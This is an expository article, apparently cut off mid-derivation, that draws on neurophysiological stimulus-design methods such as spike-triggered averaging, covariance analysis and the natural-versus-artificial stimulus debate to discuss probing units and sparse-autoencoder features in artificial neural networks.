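# Stimulus Design in Neurophysiology as a Guide to Probing Features in Artificial Networks

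## Neurons, artificial features and what an experimenter can do to each

Sensory neurophysiology is the study of how nerve cells respond to images, sounds, touch and other stimuli. In its basic experiment, a researcher places an electrode near a cell, presents a series of stimuli and works out from the recording what the cell responds to. Researchers do a similar experiment in interpretability, the branch of AI research on the inner workings of trained neural networks. They feed inputs to a network, read off the activity of one internal element and try to work out what in the input drives it. Nobody can present every possible stimulus, so the findings in both fields depend heavily on which ones the researcher picks.

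In a well-known 1959 study, Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts recorded from single fibers of the frog's optic nerve. Dehghani (2026) recounts in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* that they searched broadly for a stimulus that drove a fiber strongly, then varied its properties to find which mattered. One group of fibers responded to small dark objects, especially ones that moved intermittently, and ignored straight edges. They could not have found this by showing the frog only flashes over the whole visual field.

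### What a neuron's response is

A neuron signals with spikes, brief all-or-none electrical pulses. The usual measure of its response is the firing rate, the number of spikes in some window of time after the stimulus. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, write the expected firing rate as

$$r = f(x)$$

where x is a list of numbers that specifies the stimulus, for instance the brightness of every pixel in an image. The rule f is the neuron's response function. Writing it this way assumes that the stimulus alone determines the expected response. In reality a neuron's recent spiking matters too, and so does adaptation, the change in its response after earlier stimulation. DiMattina and Zhang set both aside by supposing that the experimenter keeps them constant.

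The notation works for anything with a measurable response. Here, "unit" means a biological neuron, an artificial neuron or a learned feature. A unit's receptive field is the part or pattern of the input that changes its response. For a cell in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes), the receptive field is a small patch of the visual field and the arrangement of light and dark within it that affects the cell's response.

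The definition needs the word "expected" because a V1 neuron may fire at quite different rates when shown the same image twice. *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex* presents recordings from a cat in which the standard deviation across repeats was roughly as large as the mean. The variance grew in proportion to the mean, roughly as in a Poisson process, where the variance of the spike count equals its mean. If a Poisson neuron averages four spikes per presentation, the standard deviation is two, so a single trial is typically off by half the mean. Reducing the standard error of the average to a tenth of the mean takes 25 repeats. Some of the variation is also related to the state of the cortex, which the stimulus does not control. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* therefore computes the ratio of variance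 to mean (the Fano factor) separately for each state, and uses only time windows in which the mouse stayed in one state for at least ten trials.

### From artificial neurons to directions

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. McCulloch and Pitts proposed a predecessor in 1943 that had only two states, on and off. Modern neurons have graded outputs, and a common function is the ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Today's language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their feed-forward layers contain neurons of this sort, and each neuron has an activation, its output, at every token. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) define a neuron as a single intermediate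 dimension of such a layer and count it as firing when its activation is positive.

Some artificial neurons, particularly in vision models, stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a label for it would have to list them all.

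The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The activations of a layer's n neurons can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. A feature, on this view, is a direction in that space that stands for some property of the input. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks use superposition when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it kept only the two most important, but at 90% sparsity it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because a readout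 along one feature's direction also picks up a little of any other active feature.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller case. Two features u and v, each either 0 or 1, are stored in the single number h = u − v. Applying a ReLU to h recovers u, and applying it to −h recovers v. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and h is zero. If each feature is independently present in one input in a hundred, both are present in one in ten thousand, and the readout captures about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout captures at most half, however rare the features are.

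Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features even though the directions do not overlap. With or without superposition, an individual neuron is a poor place to look for a single meaning, so researchers looked for the feature directions instead.

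### Sparse autoencoders

In a trained network nobody knows the directions in advance. The most common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Let a be the vector of n activations at one token in one layer. The SAE computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

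$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder. It turns a into a much longer list z, whose entries are the latents. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of a by adding up one direction per latent (a column of the matrix $W_{dec}$), each scaled by that latent's activation. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimize

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

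where the first term punishes poor reconstruction and the second, weighted by λ, punishes activity, so that most latents end up at zero on most inputs. Variants are common. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, whose SAEs cover three language models of the Qwen3 family, give each latent a learned threshold below which its activation is zero, and penalize the number of active latents instead of their total activity.

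Many papers call the latents "features". Shi and colleagues distinguish the two terms because the method still has to establish whether a latent matches any feature of the original model.

Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a blinded comparison in which a human evaluator scored the latents as much more interpretable than the neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens. Better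 training can lower that share. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations, in which only 7% were dead. Researchers still dispute whether single units of any kind are the right thing to characterize.

### The common problem

A latent has a response function r = f(x), just as a neuron does. For a latent, x is a text and r is the latent's value at one token. The model turns the text into activations, and the encoder turns those into latents. Experimenters don't know f for a neuron, and for a latent they have the formula but it is far too complicated to read. In both fields the space of stimuli is too large to cover, so the experimenter has to decide which x to try.

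The number of possible stimuli quickly becomes too large to test. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports a receptive-field measurement in which mice saw bright and dark squares on a gray screen, at 12 positions across and 12 down, for 200 milliseconds each, with 60 repeats of every condition. Showing one square at a time took 57.6 minutes. If each of the 144 positions could independently be bright, dark or gray, there would be about 5 × 10⁶⁸ different images. DiMattina and Zhang call this growth by its standard name, the curse of dimensionality, and add that an experimenter who has found a very effective stimulus cannot prove that no better one exists. The number of possible texts is at least as large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ passages of just twenty tokens, nearly all of them gibberish.

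Neurophysiologists have developed three broad families of stimulus. Noise stimuli are random patterns, and the experimenter later uses statistics to work out what the unit responds to. Parametric sweeps change one variable, such as the angle of a bar, in steps and hold the others fixed. Adaptive search uses the unit's responses so far to choose the next stimulus.

With large language models, researchers usually run a large collection of existing text through the model instead, then label each unit by reading its top-activating examples (the passages that activate it most). When there are millions of latents, another language model generally does the reading. The pipeline in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is typical. GPT-4o-mini is given the ten or so sentences with the highest activation and prompted to name their common pattern, or to answer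 "Unlabelable" if there is none. A cheaper version, in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), skips the language model and labels each latent with the five distinct tokens that activated it most. This method labeled 99% of 131,072 latents using about 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text.

Good labels are hard to produce. Feldhus and Kopf describe an early attempt to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which scored each label by how well a second model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Only about 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Labels based on the strongest activations can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the latent known as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge.

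### What the experimenter can do

Time is the main constraint when recording from a living animal. An experimenter can typically record from a cell for only a few hours, and much of that time goes to repeating stimuli because the responses are noisy. Neurons also adapt, so one stimulus can alter the response to the next. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from macaques that held their gaze still for 2.1 seconds at a time while 15 images were shown. A whole session covered between 7,500 and 15,000 different images. The experimenter also can't directly compute a living neuron's gradient, which is how much r would change if each part of x changed slightly. The gradient can only be estimated, by making small random changes to the stimulus and checking which ones go along with a higher firing rate.

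Artificial units have none of these problems. The same text produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding differences on some hardware, and one run does not affect the next. Anthropic notes that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input they like. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, gives exact gradients. A second laboratory can study an exact copy of the network, which physiologists have never been able to do with a brain. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes another technique, in which researchers record activations on one prompt and paste them into the model's run on another. The effects of such edits can be hard to interpret, because when researchers switch off one component, others sometimes change their behavior and take over its function.

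Neurophysiologists can get much of this access through a digital twin, a deep network fitted to recorded neurons and then probed in their place. Karantzas and colleagues showed their twin 1.2 million images, at least 80 times as many as a recording session allowed, and used its gradients to build images that raised or lowered a neuron's predicted response. Such results depend on how well the twin fits the neuron, so they kept a neuron only if the twin's predictions correlated above 0.4 with its average response to images left out of the training. In V1, 98% of neurons passed, compared with 52% in V4, an area further along the visual pathway. A twin may also predict poorly for stimuli unlike its training set, though a model of mouse visual cortex in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained on natural video, also predicted responses to noise patterns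 and still images accurately.

Artificial units are easier to experiment on in nearly every respect covered so far, but some of that advantage is lost when the input is text. An experimenter can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot move a token slightly from "cat" toward "dog". The gradient is still exact, but it applies to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, and a small step along it usually produces a vector that matches no token.

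Context is a second difficulty. In standard language models, which read from left to right, a latent's response at one token can depend on all the text before it, so the stimulus is the whole passage up to that point. The receptive field has no fixed location, whereas an experimenter studying a V1 neuron can find its receptive field by flashing squares on a screen and then keep later stimuli inside that patch.

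There are also a great many latents. Karantzas and colleagues analyzed 453 neurons in V1, whereas a researcher who gave one minute to each latent in the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues would need about 64 years without a break. That dictionary covers only one layer of one model.

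## White noise and the linear filter

An experimenter who doesn't know what a unit responds to can show it random patterns and average the ones that drew a response. The patterns are usually white noise, in which each element of the stimulus (each pixel of each frame, say) takes its own independent random value. Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, compare it to the snow on a television tuned to no channel. Because the stimuli don't depend on the unit, one noise sequence can test every unit in the recording at once. In principle, an experimenter could test all 34 million latents of a large dictionary with a single run of noise, instead of testing each one separately for a minute, but only if noise makes the latents respond.

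### Averaging backwards from the spike

The method came into neuroscience from research on hearing. In *Triggered Correlation*, De Boer and Kuyper (1968) used an average-response computer, a laboratory machine that averaged stretches of a signal aligned to a synchronization pulse. They took the pulses from one of the two signals they wanted to correlate. If that signal triggered a pulse each time it crossed a threshold in either direction, the machine's output was proportional to the true correlation, provided the signals were Gaussian. Triggering only on upward crossings added a systematic error.

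To compute a neuron's spike-triggered average (STA), the experimenter takes the stimulus that was on the screen a fixed time before each spike and averages these stimuli. For units with graded responses, the STA is the mean of the stimuli, each weighted by the response it drew. If a cell tends to fire when one pixel is bright and its neighbor is dark, those two pixels will be bright and dark in the STA, and all the others will average out to gray.

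The technique is also called reverse correlation because it works backward from the response to the stimulus. Ringach and Shapley point out that correlating forward from the stimulus gives the same number. Working backward only saves effort, because moments without a spike add nothing to the total.

Erich Sutter made one of the first such measurements in the visual cortex in 1975, using photographic film to add up the stimuli. According to Ringach and Shapley, he recorded the position of a moving dot on one tape and a cat neuron's spikes on another, then played the tapes back with a short delay between them. Each spike triggered a camera that exposed the same piece of film again. The resulting image showed elongated bright and dark regions, like those that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found earlier by hand. Jones and Palmer (1987), in *The two-dimensional spatial structure of simple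 receptive fields in cat striate cortex*, turned reverse correlation into a quantitative method for mapping simple cells, using small bars flashed at random positions.

### The linear-nonlinear-Poisson model

Neurons stay silent below a threshold, and their firing rates level off when the stimulus is strong. The spike-triggered average (STA) therefore doesn't describe them completely, as it would a unit that only added up its inputs with fixed weights. *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) gives a short proof that the STA is still meaningful for such neurons, as long as they fit what researchers now call the linear-nonlinear-Poisson model.

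The model has three steps. Let x be the stimulus, a list of d numbers, which for a neuron includes the last few frames as well as the current one. The first step multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give k·x, where k is the list of weights, or the linear filter. The second step passes this single number through a function g, which can be any shape, so the response function becomes

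$$f(x) = g(k\cdot x)$$

In the third step, the neuron spikes at random, with an average rate of f(x) and no influence from earlier spikes. An artificial neuron has no third step because its response is not random. A first-layer neuron in an image network fits the rest of the model exactly, with the ReLU and its offset as g.

The model avoids the curse of dimensionality. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006) use stimuli with 48 dimensions in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, so for a neuron with one filter they need to estimate only 48 weights and one curve.

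The STA supplies the weights. To get the curve, the experimenter computes k·x for every stimulus, groups stimuli with nearly equal values and averages the response in each group. Chichilnisky did this for macaque ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina. One cell's STA had a bright center with a weak dark surround. Traced back in time, it faded to zero about 200 milliseconds before the spike, so nothing earlier had affected the cell. The cell's firing rate rose ever more steeply as k·x increased.

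### Why the average points along the filter

The result is easiest to derive for Gaussian noise. Let each element of x have mean zero and variance s². By definition,

$$\mathrm{STA} = \frac{E[x\,g(k\cdot x)]}{E[g(k\cdot x)]}$$

where E is the average over all stimuli. The Gaussian density p(x) has the special property that $x_i\,p(x) = -s^2\,\partial p/\partial x_i$. Substituting this into the numerator and integrating by parts moves the derivative from p to g:

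$$E[x_i\,g(k\cdot x)] = s^2\,E\!\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\,g(k\cdot x)\right] = s^2\,k_i\,E[g'(k\cdot x)]$$

Dividing by the average response gives

$$\mathrm{STA} = s^2\,\frac{E[g'(k\cdot x)]}{E[g(k\cdot x)]}\;k$$

Everything in front of k is a single number, so the STA points along the filter whatever the shape of g. We can learn little about k from the STA's length. If g is a ReLU with no offset, for example, the STA is always about 1.25s long, because doubling k doubles both the slope and the average response.

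Chichilnisky's proof is geometric and covers more kinds of noise. It treats the filter k as a vector in the space of stimuli. Every stimulus x has a mirror image across the line along k, with the same value of k·x and therefore the same expected response. If the two stimuli are equally likely, their components perpendicular to k cancel in the average, leaving only the component along k.

The mirror argument applies only when the stimulus distribution is spherically symmetric, meaning that any two stimuli of the same length are equally likely. Gaussian white noise meets this condition, but many popular kinds of noise do not. In *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli*, Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004) simulated a neuron with an S-shaped g responding to "sparse noise", in which each stimulus has one nonzero element, either +1 or −1. The STA was tilted toward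 one of the axes. More data would not have removed the tilt, because with a single nonzero element, entry i of the average is proportional to g(k_i) − g(−k_i), a distorted copy of k_i. The distortion vanishes if the neuron is linear or if g is a plain ReLU.

Gaussian noise with correlations between its elements is easier to handle, because the experimenter can correct for the correlations afterward. Natural images are still not Gaussian after that correction, so estimating filters from them requires other methods.

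The STA also fails when the average slope E[g′] is zero, because the stimuli that evoke responses then have the same mean as the full set of stimuli.

### When the average is zero

If the response is the square of the filter's output, f(x) = (k·x)², a stimulus and its negative produce the same response. They cancel in the spike-triggered average, which is therefore zero even though the unit is highly selective. Complex cells in V1 behave approximately this way. The standard model of these cells sums the squared outputs of two filters, so the cell responds to an edge at its preferred orientation whichever side is bright.

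The information is still there, in the spread of the stimuli. The response-weighted covariance is

$$C = \frac{E[x x^{T}(k\cdot x)^2]}{E[(k\cdot x)^2]} = s^2\left(I + \frac{2\,k k^{T}}{|k|^2}\right)$$

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for equal spread in every direction. At right angles to k, the second term disappears and the variance is s², the same as in the raw noise. Along k it is 3s². The factor of three comes from the fourth moment of a Gaussian. If u is the part of the stimulus along k, the weighted variance is E[u⁴]/E[u²] = 3s⁴/s². Stimuli with large positive or large negative values of u get the most weight, which stretches the cloud in both directions at once.

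Spike-triggered covariance looks for such directions by computing the matrix C from the data and finding its eigenvectors, which are the axes of the stretched cloud. An axis with more variance than the raw noise usually excites the unit, while one with less usually suppresses it. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a complex cell with two filters, 50,000 noise stimuli and 4,298 spikes. The STA had no visible structure, but two axes had clearly more variance than the rest, and together they recovered the plane containing the two filters.

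The analysis finds the right subspace, meaning the set of directions that affect the response, but the axes are not necessarily the neuron's filters. Many different sets of filters would span the same subspace and produce the same responses. Schwartz and colleagues also simulated a neuron with four filters, each tuned to a different orientation, whose outputs it rectified, squared and added. The STA was the average of the four filters, a round spot with a surround and no orientation. An experimenter could easily have mistaken it for the receptive field of a very different cell.

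Covariance analysis also has stricter noise requirements, and is only guaranteed to work with Gaussian stimuli. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron with two suppressive filters. When they used black-and-white pixels instead of Gaussian ones, the analysis found four suppressive axes, two of them spurious. Samengo and Gollisch (2012) explain the problem in *Spike-triggered covariance* using stimuli that lie on a ring. A large value along one axis forces a small value along the other, so selecting stimuli by the first changes the variance of the second, even if the second has no effect on the unit's response. They also found that if the distribution is spherically symmetric, the variance changes by the same amount in every irrelevant direction, and the relevant ones usually still stand out.

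Both methods also assume that spikes don't depend on earlier spikes. Simoncelli and colleagues simulated a neuron with only one filter but more realistic spiking, and found a biased STA and several extra axes.

### How much data the method needs

Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, worked out how quickly the STA approaches its true value. Once there are enough spikes, the average angle between the estimated and the true filter shrinks in proportion to

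$$\sqrt{d/N}$$

where N is the number of spikes. Halving the error takes four times as many spikes, and doubling the number of dimensions takes twice as many spikes for the same accuracy. That is far better than exponential growth, but it is still a lot for a living cell. As a rule of thumb from V1 experiments, Schwartz and colleagues give at least 100 spikes per dimension. Chichilnisky's example of a small color display has 256 pixels, three colors and 15 frames, which makes 11,520 dimensions. By the V1 rule, it would take more than a million spikes, or about 32 hours of recording from a cell that fires ten times a second.

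N is the number of spikes, so showing more stimuli helps only if the unit responds to some of them. Simoncelli and colleagues describe the resulting tradeoff in choosing pixel size. Small pixels give a detailed filter with many dimensions, but they average out within the receptive field, so the neuron receives little contrast and rarely fires. Large pixels drive the neuron better but give a blocky filter.

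To test whether a spike-triggered average (STA) could have arisen by chance, experimenters can shift the spike train in time relative to the stimuli and recompute the average, repeating this for about a thousand different shifts. The real STA should have a larger magnitude than nearly all of the averages from shifted spike trains.

### Trials on image networks

Artificial networks remove the limit on recording time, and Borji and Lin (2019) took advantage of this in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*. Much of their study used classification images, a version of the method that Albert Ahumada introduced for human observers in 1996. The observer sees one of two faint signals buried in noise and says which it is. The experimenter then averages the noise separately for each answer and subtracts one average from the other. The difference estimates the template that the observer was matching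 against, and is in effect an STA with the observer's answer in place of the spike.

Borji and Lin trained a small convolutional network (one that slides the same filters across the whole image) on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of test digits correctly. They then gave it one million images of noise and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The network classified most of the noise as 8, but the averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognize as digits. Their shapes began to appear after only 10,000 images.

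Borji and Lin tested the ten averages by using them as templates in a classifier, which assigned each real digit to the template it matched best. The classifier was right 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for chance, so the templates contain information about the network but capture only a small part of what it does. Averages of actual training digits, used in the same way, scored 63.1%.

Borji and Lin also computed noise templates for logistic regression, a classifier with a single linear filter per class. These templates didn't resemble digits, yet they scored 47.6%, better than the convolutional network's legible ones. Borji and Lin suggest that the legible templates may mean convolutional networks extract features as human vision does, but the scores give that idea little support. The logistic regression templates still fell well short of the classifier's own weights, which scored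 83.8% when used as templates. One likely reason is that the choice of a class depends on all ten filters, so each average mixes several of them, much as in the neuron with four orientations.

The method did prove useful on a network that Borji and Lin had deliberately corrupted. They put a small x-shaped patch in the top left corner of half the zeros in the training set and labeled those images as ones. The network learned to classify any zero with the patch as a one, while still performing almost perfectly on clean digits. Its classification images showed a strong spot at the patch's location. This case was close to ideal for noise because the trigger was small and always in the same place.

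The method worked much worse on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Borji and Lin used one million images of structured noise, made by randomly combining patterns that are common in small photographs. ResNet152, a network of 152 layers, assigned no noise images to 564 of the 1,000 classes, so there was nothing to average for those classes. DenseNet201 left 998 classes empty. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet left 999 empty, so each put all one million images into a single class. The ResNet152 templates classified 0.18% of real photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for chance. The noise images were 32 pixels on a side, while the networks had trained on images 224 pixels on a side, and that mismatch may account for part of the failure.

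Borji and Lin also computed STAs for individual units in small networks and report that the filters matched the trained weights. The theory predicts this for the first layer, where the match tells us nothing new because those weights can be read directly. In one network, they had to replace the ReLUs with a function that also gives negative outputs, because some units were otherwise dead.

*Reconstructed spatial receptive field structures by reverse correlation technique* (Shiraishi and colleagues, 2021) examined VGG16, an image network whose convolutional layers form five blocks. For each convolutional unit, the study computed the average and covariance of the stimuli, weighted by the unit's activation. It separately measured which orientations, stripe widths and image categories the units preferred. In blocks 3 and 4, the covariance analysis recovered receptive fields that predicted these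 preferences. Units that deep are several nonlinear steps away from the image, so it makes sense that covariance would work where a single filter describes them poorly.

### Why deep units rarely respond to noise

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) notes that the receptive fields of convolutional units become larger and more complex from layer to layer, as they do along the brain's visual pathway. Both changes make white noise less effective as a probe.

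To calculate the effect of size for a unit with a single filter, let the filter k have length one and cover n pixels. White noise then gives values of k·x with a standard deviation of s, however many pixels there are. A stimulus with the same overall contrast that matches the filter perfectly gives s√n. Suppose the unit responds only when k·x is at least half that value. For a field of 5 × 5 pixels, the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations, and about one noise image in 160 exceeds it. For 14 × 14 pixels, it is 7 standard deviations, and only about one image in 800 billion does. These are the sizes of the receptive fields in the first two convolutional layers of Borji and Lin's MNIST network. Many real units have lower thresholds or respond to their pattern in several positions, so they respond to noise more often than this calculation predicts, but responses still become much rarer as the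 receptive field grows.

White noise is even less effective for units that prefer complex features. A unit that responds to an angle or a face needs several parts to appear together in the right arrangement, which white noise rarely produces. Ringach and Shapley make the same point about V2, the cortical area after V1, where some neurons prefer angles, arcs or crossing lines and would respond very poorly to white noise.

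One solution is to randomize over a smaller set of patterns. Ringach, Sapiro and Shapley (1996) proposed this for cortical cells in *A Simple Reverse Correlation Scheme for the Identification of Visual Neurons*, and a later version used random sequences of gratings (patterns of parallel stripes). With gratings, 10 to 15 minutes of recording was enough to map a V1 cell. But the experimenter has to know roughly what the cells respond to beforehand, and learns nothing about patterns outside the chosen set. Borji and Lin's structured noise had similarly mixed results. Compared with white noise, it raised the templates' score from 25.8% to 35.5% on MNIST but lowered it from 23.7% to 21.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. The main alternative for artificial networks is to follow the gradient toward a stimulus that drives the unit, instead of relying on random sampling to find one.

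### What white noise would be for a language model

The closest thing to white noise in text is a string of tokens drawn independently and uniformly from the vocabulary. Each position can be represented as a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, all zero except for a single 1. This is an extreme form of sparse noise and is far from spherically symmetric.

The resulting bias may not matter much to an experimenter who only wants to know which tokens excite a unit. Suppose the unit fits the model above, with one weight for each token at each position and a g that never decreases. Its average response to prompts with a given token at a given position is then a distorted version of that token's weight, but a token with a larger weight at that position never gets a lower average.

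The hit rate is a much bigger problem. Take prompts of ten random tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000. A unit that detects one particular token, anywhere in the prompt, responds with probability

$$\frac{10}{256{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{26{,}000}$$

One million prompts would give about 39 responses, which is plenty to identify the token. Now take a unit that detects one exact pair of adjacent tokens. There are nine places where the pair could start, so the probability is

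$$\frac{9}{256{,}000^2} \approx \frac{1}{7{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

An experimenter would have to run about 73 billion tokens to expect a single response, almost 900 times as many as the labeling pipeline described earlier needed for nearly a whole dictionary. Random prompts are also wasteful for one-token detectors, since the experimenter could run each of the 256,000 tokens once.

Most features are broader than one exact pair. If each half of the pair can be any of 1,000 tokens, such as a color word followed by an animal, the unit responds about once in 7,300 prompts, which is manageable. But with four slots of 1,000 tokens each, the rate drops to about once in 600 million prompts, and every further condition on the context lowers it more.

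The neurons described in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) illustrate the range. One neuron in the first layer responds to tokens corresponding to "Answer", which random prompts would contain fairly often. Another, twelve layers later, relates to responses to questions about word associations, which random tokens will almost never form.

For the latents of a sparse autoencoder, the experimenter can also record the encoder's value before the ReLU sets negative values to zero. That value changes with every prompt, even when the latent's output is zero, so every prompt provides information. Averaging it over a few million random prompts would show how much each token raises or lowers it. The average would still reveal little about combinations, because the extra effect of two tokens together appears only in prompts that contain both.

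The experimenter can use Gaussian noise by replacing the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, with random vectors. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, a ten-token prompt has 40,960 dimensions. At 100 responses per dimension, the experimenter needs about four million responses, which is practical to collect from a model but not from a neuron. The noise is also spherically symmetric, so the proof applies to any unit that fits the linear-nonlinear model.

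But hardly any of these stimuli resemble text. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given embedding. If the model's 256,000 embeddings pointed in random directions, even the one nearest to the random vector would typically have a cosine of only about 0.07 with it. Real embeddings cluster, so the actual figure differs, but the inputs would still be unlike anything in the model's training. A filter that describes how a latent responds to these stimuli may therefore poorly describe how it responds to sentences.

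Adding a little Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a real sentence avoids this, but then the noise is hardly needed. The integration by parts above works for any smooth response function, not only for g(k·x), and in general it gives

$$E[x\,f(x)] = s^2\,E[\nabla f(x)]$$

where ∇f is the gradient. For Gaussian noise, the STA is therefore the average gradient, divided by the average response and multiplied by s². In a language model, a single run of backpropagation gives all 40,960 numbers of the gradient at a sentence, whereas each noisy copy of the sentence gives one number. This is probably why response-weighted averaging does not seem to have caught on for language models, where researchers mostly start from real text.

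## Natural stimuli against designed stimuli

Neurophysiologists have long disagreed about whether showing a unit real-world input is a good way to find out what it responds to. The December 2005 issue of *Nature Neuroscience* printed the two positions back to back. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argued that research on the early visual pathway needs natural stimuli. Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, defended designed stimuli such as bars and gratings. A researcher who labels a latent by reading real text is using the approach Felsen and Dan defended, and the objections to natural images apply to natural text too.

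### The 2005 exchange

Felsen and Dan start from the goal of understanding how neural circuits process the stimuli that animals encounter in nature. That requires knowing how neurons respond to such stimuli, but most of what physiologists know comes from simple parametric ones. This argument for using natural stimuli matters only if responses to simple stimuli are a poor guide to responses to natural ones.

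An experiment on cats gave some evidence that neurons can be more sensitive to the features they prefer in natural images than in designed patterns. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, recorded from 50 neurons in V1. They estimated each cell's preferred features and measured how steeply its response rose with the contrast of those features. They then compared natural images with random patterns built separately for each cell, so that every frame matched a natural image in overall contrast and in the contrast of a preferred feature. The 14 complex cells in this test were more sensitive to their features in natural images, although the standard model of a complex cell predicts equal responses to the two sets. The test found no difference in 14 simple cells. The complex cells were more sensitive to natural images because of the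 way these images line up light and dark across scales to form edges.

Rust and Movshon agree that a good model must predict responses to natural scenes, but they object to using natural scenes to build it. By 2005, physiologists had extended the standard model of V1 with additional filters, adjustments for brightness and contrast, adaptation, and suppression by stimuli outside the receptive field. Rust and Movshon say that all of these discoveries were made with synthetic stimuli. Photographs contain many properties that vary together, so when a neuron responds to one, the experimenter can't tell which property caused the response. Identifying that property requires a good model of the neuron, which is what the experiment was supposed to produce.

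They also argue that models fitted to natural images had predicted responses badly because most of them were versions of the old model, with a filter or two and a nonlinearity, and lacked mechanisms that physiologists already knew about. If a model that included those mechanisms still failed on natural scenes, the failure would not show what was missing, and finding out would take stimuli designed for the purpose.

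Rust and Movshon add that nobody had shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the extended model could not capture. But they concede that nobody could yet fit the whole extended model to a single cell, which makes this claim weaker than it sounds. The cat experiment by Felsen and colleagues supports both sides. They found an effect that the standard model had missed, but their comparison depended on the matched random patterns, and they needed further synthetic images to trace the cause.

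Later results mostly favored designed stimuli for building models. Medical Xpress (2008) reported that a model of the early visual system, which Mante and colleagues built from responses to gratings, predicted responses to natural scenes. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* uses artificial stimuli to show that a vision model needed a correction before it could reproduce basic facts about masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. The corrected model was still competitive on a large database of natural images, so scores on that database were little help in deciding which version was right. As a compromise, *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* recommends "motion clouds", moving textures that contain many orientations at once, as natural scenes do, in a mixture the experimenter controls.

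### Why whitening is not enough

Part of the dispute is mathematical. The proof that the STA points along a unit's filter requires spherically symmetric stimuli, but natural stimuli are correlated and asymmetric. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*, separate the effects of correlation and asymmetry using a simulated neuron with two inputs. Its weights are 0.3 and −0.15, and its nonlinearity g is a ReLU.

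Suppose first that the stimulus is Gaussian noise in which each input has variance 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The STA is then proportional to the covariance matrix C times the filter:

$$C\,k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ -0.15 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 \\ 0.09 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second input suppresses the neuron but appears to excite it, because the second input tends to be high when the first is high. Whitening, which here means multiplying the STA by the inverse of C, recovers the correct weights.

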